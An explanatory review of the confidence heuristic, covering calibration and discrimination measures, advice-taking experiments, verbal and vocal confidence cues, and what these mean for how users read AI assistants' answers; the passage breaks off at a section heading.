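# Why people trust confident sources, and what this means for AI assistants

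## Expressed confidence, accuracy and how trust is measured

People who cannot check what others tell them often judge it by how sure the speaker sounds. Suppose a traveller without a map asks two passers-by the way to the post office. A man immediately tells her to turn left at the bank and go straight on. A woman says it is probably to the right, but that she has not been there for a while. The traveller will most likely turn left. The man may have answered quickly because he knows the town, or only because he likes to answer quickly.

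The confidence heuristic is the habit of assuming that a more confident source is better informed. Psychologists have studied it in courtrooms, clinics, elections and markets. It also matters for AI assistants, because their users often misjudge which answers are right. Researchers in psychology, engineering and computer science have all contributed to this work, but they sometimes use the same word to mean different things.

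### What a speaker believes and what a listener hears

Suppose a traveller asks a local where the post office is. The local's internal confidence is how likely she thinks her answer is to be right. Her expressed confidence is how sure she seems, judging by her words, voice, manner or a stated number. Her accuracy is whether the post office is where she said. The traveller observes only her expressed confidence and has to guess the other two.

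A person can sound equally confident whether or not they know the answer. In *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*, Birch, Severson and Baimel (2020) showed children videos in which two women name the picture inside a covered box. One says with certainty that it is a rabbit, and the other guesses, with many pauses, that it might be a puppy. In one version both women have looked inside the box, and in another neither has, but the first woman sounds just as certain in both.

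The confidence people express can also depend partly on who will hear it, even when the evidence is the same. In *Private–public mappings in human prefrontal cortex*, Bang, Ershadmanesh and colleagues (2020) had 28 people judge whether a cloud of moving dots drifted left or right, then report their confidence on a scale from 1 to 6. Each person worked with a simulated partner, and the more confident answer became the pair's decision. The partners were as accurate as the participants, but some habitually reported high confidence and others low. A participant who always reported more confidence than a partner would overrule that partner even when the partner was right, so pairs did best when both used the scale in the same way. Participants learned which partner they had only after judging the dots, yet they reported more confidence when paired with confident partners than with cautious ones,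 for dots of equal clarity.

### Calibration and discrimination

A source is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well a source's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of how high that confidence is on average. A source can have either one without the other. In the invented example below, three residents give a traveller the same ten answers, six right and four wrong, and differ only in the confidence they state.

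| Answer | Correct? | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 4 | right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | wrong | 60% | 80% | 85% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| 7 | right | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| 8 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| 9 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| 10 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 85% |

Ana is perfectly calibrated because she always says 60% and is right six times in ten, but her confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same case of a constant 60% to show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination. Ben is also calibrated. Four of his five 80% answers are right, as are two of his five 40% answers, so a traveller who double-checks the 40% answers will catch three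 of his four errors. Chloe is badly overconfident, but she is always a little less sure when she is wrong, so someone who had checked her past answers against the town could separate the right ones from the wrong ones without a mistake. A stranger who didn't know her record would hear 85% and follow her directions.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

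$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of answers, M is the number of bins, B<sub>m</sub> is the set of answers in bin m, and acc and conf are the share of correct answers and the average confidence in that bin. A perfect score is 0, which Ana and Ben both get. With bins ten percentage points wide, Chloe's six right answers have a gap of 0.05 and her four wrong ones a gap of 0.85, so her error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. With bins twenty points wide, all her answers fall into one bin, with average confidence 0.91 and accuracy 0.60, and her error drops to 0.31 even though her answers and confidence are the same. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, object that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins. The formula also uses absolute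 gaps, so the score doesn't show whether a source is too sure or not sure enough.

For discrimination, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in full). It is the probability that a right answer, picked at random, carries higher confidence than a wrong answer picked at random:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{R}\,N_{W}} \sum_{i=1}^{N_R}\sum_{j=1}^{N_W} \Bigl[\, I(C_i > C_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, I(C_i = C_j) \Bigr]$$

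N<sub>R</sub> and N<sub>W</sub> are the numbers of right and wrong answers, C<sub>i</sub> and C<sub>j</sub> are the confidence in a right and a wrong answer, and I is 1 when the condition in its brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ties are commonly given half a point, because otherwise a source with constant confidence would score 0.

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. All of Ana's pairs are ties, so her AUC is 0.5. Ben's right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the lower in 2 and the same in 10. Counting each tie as half, his AUC is 17/24, or about 0.71. Chloe's AUC is 1. AUC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so Chloe's would stay the same if she lowered every value by forty points.

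The Brier score reflects both properties in a single number. It is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Ben scores 0.20, Ana 0.24 and Chloe 0.29.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUC harder to interpret and less useful in deployment, since it does not show whether the confidence figures mean anything. Yona and colleagues want researchers to put discrimination first, because a system that withholds its doubtful answers has to identify them. They simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUC of 0.71, the same as Ben's. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. At an AUC of 0.85 it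 still had to discard about 28%. Which property matters more depends partly on who uses the confidence figures. An engineer with a long record of Chloe's answers can rescale her figures, but a traveller who meets her once has to take them at face value and so needs calibration as well as discrimination.

Terms vary between fields. Psychologists who study witnesses and advisers often call a source well calibrated if it is confident when right and hesitant when wrong, which is closer to discrimination as defined here. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, use "metacognitive sensitivity" for how closely a person's confidence follows their accuracy from trial to trial.

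### Trust and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean either a feeling or acting on that feeling. In *Trust in automation*, a review of how people work with machines, Lee and See distinguish the two. They define trust as the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she could lose something, and they treat reliance as behaviour. The traveller trusts the confident man if she believes he will get her to the post office, and relies on him if she turns left. She might also turn left while trusting him little, because the street on the right is closed. Lee and See note that operators may also trust an automatic system but not use it, because they don't have time to switch it on.

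Over-reliance means accepting a source's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting an answer that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and found no agreed way to measure whether people avoid both errors. Counting how often people follow the advice is not enough, because someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 90% of the time will do well on most tasks without telling good advice from bad.

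Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by watching choices, and the two are only loosely related. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) asked about 300 people to predict whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI system offered a prediction for each student, 4 of them deliberately wrong. Participants' trust ratings correlated with how often they agreed with the system at only r = 0.25, which means that differences in stated trust accounted for about 6% of the differences in agreement. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) compared ratings of a human adviser's credibility with the adviser's influence on people's estimates, and found correlations of 0.44 in one study and 0.20 in another. Surveys of how much people trust a source are therefore weak evidence of what they will do with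 its answers.

Agreement with advice is also a flawed measure of reliance, because a person may have already reached the same answer on her own. To tell whether the advice influenced her, a researcher has to know what she thought before she received it.

### The advice experiment

In the standard design, which psychologists call the judge–advisor system, a participant makes a first estimate, receives advice and then gives a revised estimate. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* (Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman, 2026) used a typical version. Participants looked at a picture of many animals for six seconds, estimated how many there were and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. They then saw another participant's estimate and confidence rating, and could change their own estimate. The researchers paid participants for accuracy and gave no feedback until the end, so nobody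 could learn during the task how good the advice was.

The outcome is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the revised estimate covers:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{revised estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a participant first guesses 60 animals, sees someone else's guess of 100 and settles on 75. She has moved her estimate by 15, out of the 40 between her first guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 15/40, or 0.375. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. If the advice equals her first guess, the formula divides by zero and the trial can't be used.

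When two people guess equally well, the best policy is to average their guesses, which means giving the other person's guess a weight of 0.5. People usually give advice less weight than this. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that respondents tended to put more weight on their own opinion than on the adviser's. The average weight on advice was 0.37 in Gradassi and colleagues' animal task and 0.30 in a second task, where participants forecast state results in the 2020 US presidential election.

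Participants in the animal task gave more weight to advice from a highly confident peer than from an unconfident one. The difference in weight of advice was 0.12 when participants were unsure of themselves and 0.05 when they were sure.

The same average weight can result from very different behaviour. A mean of 0.4 could come from ten people who each moved 40% of the way, or from four who copied the advice and six who ignored it. In the animal task, participants compromised in 72% of rounds, kept their first estimate in 19% and copied the peer in 9%. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues pooled more than 100,000 observations from 49 advice studies in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*. They also found that compromise was the most common response overall, but in some of the studies people refused advice more often than they compromised. The weight also measures only how far the advice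 moved someone's estimate. The participant who moved from 60 to 75 scores 0.375 whether the picture held 100 animals or 50, so a researcher who wants to detect over-reliance also has to record whether the advice was right.

Asking people for a first answer may change how they respond to an AI's prediction. Spillner and colleagues had half their participants decide before seeing the prediction. This group accepted wrong predictions more often than participants who saw the prediction immediately. Some earlier studies suggested the opposite, so the direction of the effect probably depends on the task.

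### Language models and the text a user reads

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next, the software selects one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. An AI assistant is a conversational product built on such a model. For a question x and an answer y made of T tokens, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

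$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Long answers get low probabilities simply because there are more numbers to multiply, so to compare answers of different lengths, researchers often take the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens. Here, the cube root is about 0.71.

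These probabilities are the closest thing a model has to internal confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave models multiple-choice questions, recorded the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and rescaled them to add up to one. For short written answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". Confidence in open-ended answers is harder to measure because a fact can be worded in many ways, and the probability of one wording is not the probability that the fact is right.

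Users ordinarily see none of these numbers. Steyvers and colleagues explain their method with an invented example in which a model gives option C a probability of 0.46, but a person who reads its explanation puts the chance that C is right at 0.95. An assistant can write "I am 80% sure", but that sentence is generated text like the rest of the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its statements of confidence are not, and vice versa. They also reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For all nine, the reports gave results on dozens of capability and safety tests but no figure for calibration.

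## Why following the confident speaker often works

A user who reads an assistant's answer without seeing its probabilities is in much the same position as a traveller asking a stranger for directions. Following the more confident speaker is often sensible when the source is a person, because people who know more tend to sound more confident. J. P. Thomas and R. G. McFadyen modelled this idea mathematically in 1995 and named it the confidence heuristic.

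### Two people who want the same outcome

*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) explains the model with two friends, Ava and Ben, choosing between a Thai and an Italian restaurant. Ava's sister has eaten at both and found the Thai one much better. Ben knows nothing about either. Both friends most want to eat together at the better restaurant, but they would rather eat together at the worse one than fail to agree and miss the meal. Ava will probably speak with more confidence than Ben, and Ben does well to go along with her even if she never mentions her sister.

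In game theory, a common-interest game with asymmetric information is one in which the same outcome is best for both players, but one knows more than the other. Thomas and McFadyen assumed that people express confidence in proportion to the strength of their evidence, and that listeners find confident messages more persuasive than tentative ones. They proved that pairs who behave this way reliably reach the best joint choice.

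A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a meal together is worth 2 to each friend at the better restaurant and 1 at the worse one, and a missed meal is worth 0. Ava is 80% sure that the Thai restaurant is better. Ben now has a little evidence of his own and is 60% sure that the Italian one is. If neither restaurant had an advantage at the start, and the friends got their evidence independently, the odds in favour of the Thai restaurant are

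$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-q}{q} = \frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 2.67$$

where p is Ava's confidence in the Thai restaurant and q is Ben's confidence in the Italian one. Odds of 2.67 to 1 correspond to a probability of 73%, so going to the Thai restaurant is worth 1.73 to each friend on average, and going to the Italian one 1.27. The odds are above 1 whenever p is greater than q, which means the pair always does best by following whoever is surer.

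Ben also has no reason to exaggerate. If he claims to be 95% sure, Ava will follow him to the Italian restaurant and he will lose as much as she does. Thomas and McFadyen thought a social norm leads people to match their expressed confidence to their evidence, while Pulford and colleagues suggest the behaviour may be automatic or even instinctive.

The result depends on several conditions:

- Both people want the same outcome. A used-car dealer knows more about the car than the buyer does, but he would praise it either way. When Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025), in *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, let the better-informed partner profit from the other's mistake, some tried to deceive.
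- The person with better evidence sounds surer because of it.
- Both people use the same scale. If Ben says "definitely" where Ava would say "probably", his weaker evidence may win.
- Their evidence is independent and usually points the right way. If both have heard the same false rumour, the surer one may simply have heard it more often.

Confidence matters most when the reasons for an answer are hard to put into words, as when judging whether one face looks like another. Someone who can show why an answer is correct may persuade others without sounding sure.

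### How much a sure answer is worth

Most speakers don't give percentages, so a listener has to make do with whether they sound sure or hesitant. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much she can learn from that. Take an invented source that is right 70% of the time. It sounds sure in 80% of its right answers and in 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the listener will hear:

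| | Sounds sure | Sounds hesitant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Share right | 86% | 40% | 70% |

For a sure answer, the calculation is

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{sure})=\frac{0.7\times 0.8}{0.7\times 0.8+0.3\times 0.3}=\frac{0.56}{0.65}\approx 0.86$$

Before hearing the speaker's tone, the listener should give the answer a 70% chance of being right. A confident tone raises that to 86%, and a hesitant tone lowers it to 40%.

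The tone is even more useful when two sources disagree. Suppose two passers-by both have this record and make their mistakes independently. One is sure that the post office is to the left, and the other thinks, hesitantly, that it is to the right. The chance that the sure one is right and the hesitant one is wrong is 0.56 × 0.21, or about 0.118, while the chance of the reverse is 0.09 × 0.14, or about 0.013. A traveller who follows the sure passer-by will therefore be right in about 90% of such disagreements.

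A confident tone is informative only if the source sounds sure more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a source gets 70 of 100 answers right. If it sounds sure in all 100, a sure answer is right 70% of the time, so the listener learns nothing from the tone. The same is true if it sounds sure in half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, since sure and hesitant answers are then both right 70% of the time.

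A source that almost always sounds sure can still give a useful warning when it hesitates. If a source is right 70% of the time, and sounds sure in 99% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, its sure answers are right 72% of the time, barely more than its average. Its hesitant answers are right only 19% of the time, but they make up fewer than four in every hundred.

### Do better-informed people sound surer?

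Pulford and colleagues ran the first experiments to test both whether better evidence makes people more confident and whether that confidence persuades others. In the first, 56 students worked in pairs to identify a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a computer-made likeness of the suspect, like those British police build from witnesses' descriptions. On most trials, one partner's likeness closely resembled one of the photographs and the other's resembled none of them. The partners took turns having the better likeness. They could talk for two minutes but couldn't show each other their likenesses, and then each chose a face. They earned 40p each if both chose the right face, 20p each if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they chose different faces.

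The second experiment used an easier task, in which 82 students judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a target shape. The partners in each pair saw the same two shapes but, without knowing it, had different targets. One partner's target was close in size to one of the shapes, and the other's was midway between them. In the third experiment, 78 students did the same task, with some pairs talking face to face and others typing messages from separate rooms.

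| | Faces | Shapes | Shapes, by speech or text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence with strong evidence (0–100) | 70 | 84 | 82 |
| Average confidence with weak evidence (0–100) | 57 | 68 | 71 |
| Both chose the answer that the strong evidence pointed to | 60.9% | 85.8% | 84.8% |
| Both chose another answer | 31.9% | 7.9% | 9.6% |
| Partners chose different answers | 7.1% | 6.3% | 5.6% |

People with strong evidence were more confident in all three experiments, and their partners usually followed them. In a pilot study, people who saw the weak likenesses chose the target face only 7% of the time if they worked alone, but 60% of the time if they could talk to a better-informed partner. Less-informed partners also had some influence. People with strong likenesses chose the target 73% of the time alone and 66% after talking to a partner who knew less.

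The lower success rate with faces has at least two causes. Partners spent much of their time comparing ears and eyebrows, which left less time to say how sure they were. Some people also picked the wrong photograph despite having a good likeness. If they persuaded their partner to choose it too, the researchers counted the trial as a success for the partner with weak evidence, so 60.9% probably understates how often the better-informed partner persuaded the other.

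The researchers expected pairs to do better face to face, where they could see expressions and hear tone of voice, but found no significant difference between speech and text. The partner with strong evidence suggested an answer first on 73% of trials. People who more often suggested an answer first were also more persuasive, whether their evidence was strong (r = 0.40) or weak (r = 0.43). Among people with weak evidence, those with more dominant personalities persuaded their partners more often, so a forceful manner can sometimes persuade others even when the speaker knows little.

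These experiments leave some doubt about whether confidence was what persuaded people. Participants rated their confidence after the discussion, when they already knew whether their partner agreed, and agreement may have made them surer. In the face task they also gave reasons, which could have persuaded their partners. The shape task is better evidence for the confidence heuristic because the conversations were very short, and some pairs did little more than name a shape and agree.

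### When two people pool their confidence

In Pulford and colleagues' experiments, one partner always had better evidence on the trials that counted. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, instead studied pairs who saw the same displays but might perceive them differently. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* (Frith, 2012) describes the task. Two displays, each with six striped patches, appeared briefly one after the other, and one patch in one of the displays had a slightly different contrast. Each partner said which display contained that patch. If they disagreed, they discussed it and gave a joint answer.

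When the partners were about equally good at the task, their joint answers were more accurate than the better partner's own. They got this benefit without being told which answers were right, but only if they talked. Pairs developed their own vocabulary for confidence, and one used a scale that ran from "saw it well" to "only saw a blank". The sooner a pair settled on a small set of phrases, the more it gained from working together.

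Pairs with very different abilities did worse than their better member. A short calculation shows how this can happen even if both partners report their confidence honestly. Suppose each partner's confidence is the strength of the difference they saw, divided by the usual amount of noise in their vision, and the pair chooses the display with the greater total confidence. If s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> are the partners' sensitivities, meaning how well they detect small differences in contrast, the pair's sensitivity is

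$$s_{\text{pair}}=\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Two partners who each have a sensitivity of 1 have a joint sensitivity of 1.41. If one has a sensitivity of 1 and the other 0.3, their joint sensitivity is only 0.92, so the stronger partner would do better alone. This happens whenever the weaker partner's sensitivity is less than about 41% of the stronger partner's.

Unlike in the restaurant example, following the surer partner isn't always best here, because some displays are harder than others for both partners. If the more sensitive partner is unsure, there was probably little to see, and the other's strong impression is more likely to be noise. A pair that knew both sensitivities could give the better partner's confidence more weight and reach 1.04 instead of 0.92.

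Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, tested the simpler rule of always taking the more confident partner's answer, using the recorded answers of 29 pairs in a similar task. The rule was more accurate than the better partner alone when the weaker partner had more than about 60% of the better one's sensitivity, and less accurate when the gap was larger. It matched the accuracy of the pairs' actual joint decisions when partners were well matched, but unequal pairs did better than the rule. Pairs in general tended to side with the partner whose confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

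Partners may also differ in how confident they usually sound. In *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026) gave general-knowledge tests to 105 pairs. When one member was habitually confident and the other less so, pairs improved more on their individual scores if they discussed the questions than if they only saw each other's answers and confidence ratings. The researchers suggest that discussion lets people question each other's reasoning as well as compare how sure they are.

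In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) had people judge displays alone, then paired each person's answers with those of someone similarly accurate, without the two interacting. He also rescaled the confidence ratings so that nobody gained influence by giving high ratings throughout. The more confident person's answer was correct 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Well-matched partners can still go wrong if the same evidence misleads both.

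He then applied the same rule to judgments of which line was longer or which shape had the larger area, including some items that most people got wrong:

| | Items most people got right | Items most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Surer person's answer | 85.9% | 19.9% |
| Better member of the pair | 82.5% | 26.6% |

On the misleading items, taking the less confident person's answer gave 31.9% correct, which was better than either member of the pair did alone. Koriat argues that people draw on much the same pool of clues, and feel sure when the clues they happen to consider agree. A confident answer is therefore likely to be the one most other people would give, and that answer is usually but not always right. When two people disagree, the surer one is probably right about whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, but probably wrong about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra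 or Sydney.

Koriat notes that someone who can't tell whether a question is misleading will generally still gain from following the more confident person. On his figures, this rule gains 3.4 percentage points over the better individual on ordinary questions and loses 6.7 on misleading ones, so it helps overall as long as fewer than about a third of the questions are misleading.

### Bias or sound inference?

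Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, also used the term "confidence heuristic", without knowing of Thomas and McFadyen's paper. In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional advisers who had estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident one. Wake Forest University (2001), in an early account of the research, reported that the advisers assessed 24 stocks and that two thirds of participants would rather have hired the overconfident adviser.

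The students also thought that the overconfident adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, how many predictions they thought each adviser got right depended partly on the adviser's confidence. Yet someone who gives a stock a 90% chance of rising and someone who gives it 70% are both predicting a rise, so they will both be right or both be wrong. If seven out of ten such stocks rise, the 70% adviser has a Brier score of 0.21 and the 90% adviser has a worse score, 0.25.

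The students' reasoning would have been sound if both advisers had been calibrated. A calibrated adviser who says 90% about some stocks and 10% about others knows more than one who says 60% and 40%. But the students applied this reasoning to an adviser whose extreme figures did not match his accuracy. The choice was also hypothetical, so they lost no money by choosing a poor adviser.

People with money at stake seem to use confidence more cautiously. Even when participants in Gradassi and colleagues' experiments were unsure and the peer was sure, they gave the peer's guess an average weight of only 0.50 in the animal task and 0.37 in the election task. A weight of 0.50 is right for two equally good guesses. If the peer's typical error is half as large as the participant's, and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.80. Participants didn't know how accurate their peers were, so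 it isn't clear what weight they should have used. But they were hardly deferring blindly, since on average they never moved more than halfway toward the peer's guess.

Some people take high confidence as a bad sign. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Low scorers rated highly confident forecasters as more expert, while high scorers rated moderately confident forecasters as more expert unless the situation allowed for great certainty. The pattern appeared whether participants rated a single forecaster or chose between forecasters, on subjects including financial advice and sports results.

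The reflective participants may have considered how much anyone could know. No one can be 95% sure of most match results, so a forecaster who claims to be is probably overlooking something. Checking one's first impression, as these participants did, is evidently different from enjoying thought. Price and Stone found some evidence that students who enjoy effortful thinking had a stronger preference for the overconfident adviser.

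Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. Some could seem more expert even while lowering their average confidence, as long as they varied it more. This is a sensible cue for listeners to use, because confidence that never varies can't show which predictions are more likely to be right. But variation alone proves little about a forecaster's skill, since he could vary his confidence at random.

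Following the more confident speaker looks more like a sound inference that people apply too widely than a simple bias. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "heuristic" in 1957, used it for a rule of thumb that often leads to a good decision but doesn't guarantee one. The habit is such a rule when the speakers are about equally able and have no reason to mislead. It fails when confidence comes from temperament or from a mistake many people share, and a listener who meets a speaker only once often can't tell whether either is true.

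How much harm such a failure does depends on what else the listener could have done. Suppose a wrong turn would delay the traveller by 20 minutes, and asking a nearby shopkeeper who certainly knows the way would take 4 minutes. If she believes that sure answers are right 86% of the time, she expects to lose 0.14 × 20 = 2.8 minutes by trusting the man who told her to turn left, so she doesn't ask the shopkeeper. If the man sounds sure whatever he says and is right only 70% of the time, the expected loss is 6 minutes, and she should have asked. With no shopkeeper around, turning left would still be better than guessing.

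## The words, voice and fluency from which people read confidence

The man who told the traveller to turn left sounded sure because he didn't say "probably", spoke firmly and answered at once. Dubourg (2025) lists a confident intonation and a quick answer among the cues from which people infer knowledge, along with being older and wearing glasses. Some of these cues are better signs of knowledge than others, and people who know nothing can produce several of them.

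### Hedges, intensifiers and numbers

Speakers sound less sure when they use hedges such as "probably" and surer when they use intensifiers such as "definitely". Confident wording sometimes goes with being right. *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* used data from 299 replications, in which researchers repeated an earlier study to see if they would get the same result. Studies that held up tended to have confident and detailed descriptions. The wording helped predict whether a study would hold up even after the analysts allowed for its design, results and authors, possibly because the original researchers knew how solid their findings were.

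But anyone can leave out a hedge. In Bangor University's *Five ways to tell if someone is an expert, or just confident* (2022), a linguist points out that experts may know exactly what they can't be sure about, while non-experts may confidently repeat nonsense they believe. Some expressions that sound like doubt may even be more common among people who know more. Paik and van Swol (2021) had 128 pairs solve a problem after giving one partner better information, without telling the pair who had it. The better-informed partners spoke more words and used more tag questions, such as "isn't it?". A listener who took tag questions as a sign of doubt could have trusted the wrong partner.

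Packard and Berger (2017) found a similar reversal in product reviews and recommendations. People are more likely to choose a product if someone says "I recommend it" rather than "I liked it", because they infer that a speaker who recommends it likes it more and knows more about such products. But less knowledgeable consumers are especially likely to say "I recommend it", because they are less aware that tastes differ. A shopper who knows nothing else about the speakers may therefore find novices more persuasive than experts.

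A numerical probability is less vague than a hedge, and a listener can later compare it with the speaker's record. At first, though, it is only another expression of confidence. Students in Price and Stone's experiments took an adviser's extreme percentages as a sign of knowledge, even though the adviser was overconfident.

### Specific details

Bower, Han and colleagues (2024), in *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, tested how much a few written words reveal about a person's knowledge. They asked 100 people to describe pictures from categories such as basketball and famous authors, including anything specific they knew. The same people answered 30 multiple-choice questions in each category. Another 160 people then compared two people's descriptions of the same pictures and judged who had probably done better on the questions.

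The typical description was only seven words. The judges chose correctly 65% of the time with one description from each person, and 74% with twelve. Even someone who knew both people's scores on half the questions could have predicted who did better on the other half only 79% of the time.

Specific details were a good sign of knowledge. The description "Orlando Bloom - long hair" contains one specific statement, the name, because anyone can see the hair. People who got more than 90% of the questions right averaged 1.68 specific statements per description, compared with 0.55 for those who got fewer than half right. There was no clear evidence that people who knew more wrote longer descriptions.

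The judges also favoured people who gave specific details, but those who knew little about the subject often gave credit for false ones. One participant, for instance, called Stephen King the writer of *Jurassic Park*, which is by Michael Crichton. Bower and colleagues modelled the judges' choices between two people, A and B, as

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{choose A})}{P(\text{choose B})}=w_0+0.32\,(n_A-n_B)-0.36\,\theta\,(m_A-m_B)$$

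where n is the number of specific statements each person made, m is how many of those were false, θ is the share of questions the judge answered correctly, and w<sub>0</sub> is a constant. A true detail adds 0.32 to A's side. A false one adds 0.32 − 0.36θ, which shrinks as the judge's knowledge grows. A similar model shows how much each detail really indicated about A's knowledge. Converted into odds, the estimates are:

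| | One more true detail | One more false detail |
|---|---|---|
| Odds that A really knows more | +25% | −4% |
| Odds that a judge scoring 50% chooses A | +38% | +15% |
| Odds that a judge scoring 75% chooses A | +38% | +5% |
| Odds that a judge scoring 90% chooses A | +38% | about 0% |

Only about 14% of the specific statements were false, so it isn't clear how well the judges would cope with a source that made up details more often.

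A precise figure probably works much the same way. "It's 350 metres past the bank" sounds as if the speaker has looked at a map, but a traveller without a map can't tell whether the distance was measured or made up.

### Pitch, loudness, speed and intonation

Confident speakers tend to talk louder, faster and at a lower pitch, and to let their pitch fall at the end of a sentence. Listeners take these features as signs of confidence. *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence* (Guyer, Briñol and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research on both speakers and listeners. In one study in the review, people who gave wrong answers to trivia questions used rising intonation, where the pitch goes up over a word or sentence, twice as often as falling intonation. In others, researchers digitally raised or lowered a speaker's pitch, and the lower version sounded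 more confident and was more persuasive.

Much of the research on speakers uses actors or volunteers told to sound confident or doubtful, so it may partly capture stereotypes. In *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by recording made-up words, such as "bazin", and using software to vary their pitch, loudness and speed at random. Twenty French speakers each heard 880 pairs of these recordings in two sessions a week apart. In one session they chose the voice that sounded more certain, and in the other the voice that seemed to be lying. The researchers then compared the chosen recordings with the rejected ones to find which patterns of pitch, loudness and speed influenced these choices.

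Speakers seemed both unsure and dishonest if they started softly, spoke slowly and raised their pitch at the end. An honest speaker who is unsure may therefore sound like a liar. English and Spanish speakers with no exposure to French heard certainty in the same voices, which suggests that the pattern is not a convention of one language. Goupil and colleagues think it comes from mental effort, which disrupts a voice's usual tendency to start strongly and then fall.

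Context affected judgments of honesty much more than judgments of certainty. In a second experiment, 17 of 20 listeners rated the firm voices as more certain. Another 20 heard the same recordings but believed that the speakers were playing poker and might be bluffing. Eight thought the hesitant speakers were lying, seven thought the firm speakers were, and five didn't clearly distinguish between them. Some listeners expect liars to use a firm voice because it is easy to fake.

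Average pitch had no clear effect in the first experiment, unlike in the studies that Guyer and colleagues describe. Goupil and colleagues suggest that a low voice affects how dominant a person seems, while changes in pitch within a word better indicate how sure the person is at that moment.

A speaker also doesn't have to do much to sound sure. According to *Segmental and suprasegmental encoding of speaker confidence in Wuxi dialect vowels*, listeners in earlier research judged English sentences spoken in a neutral voice to be close in confidence to those spoken in a confident voice.

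### Whether the voice gives away a wrong answer

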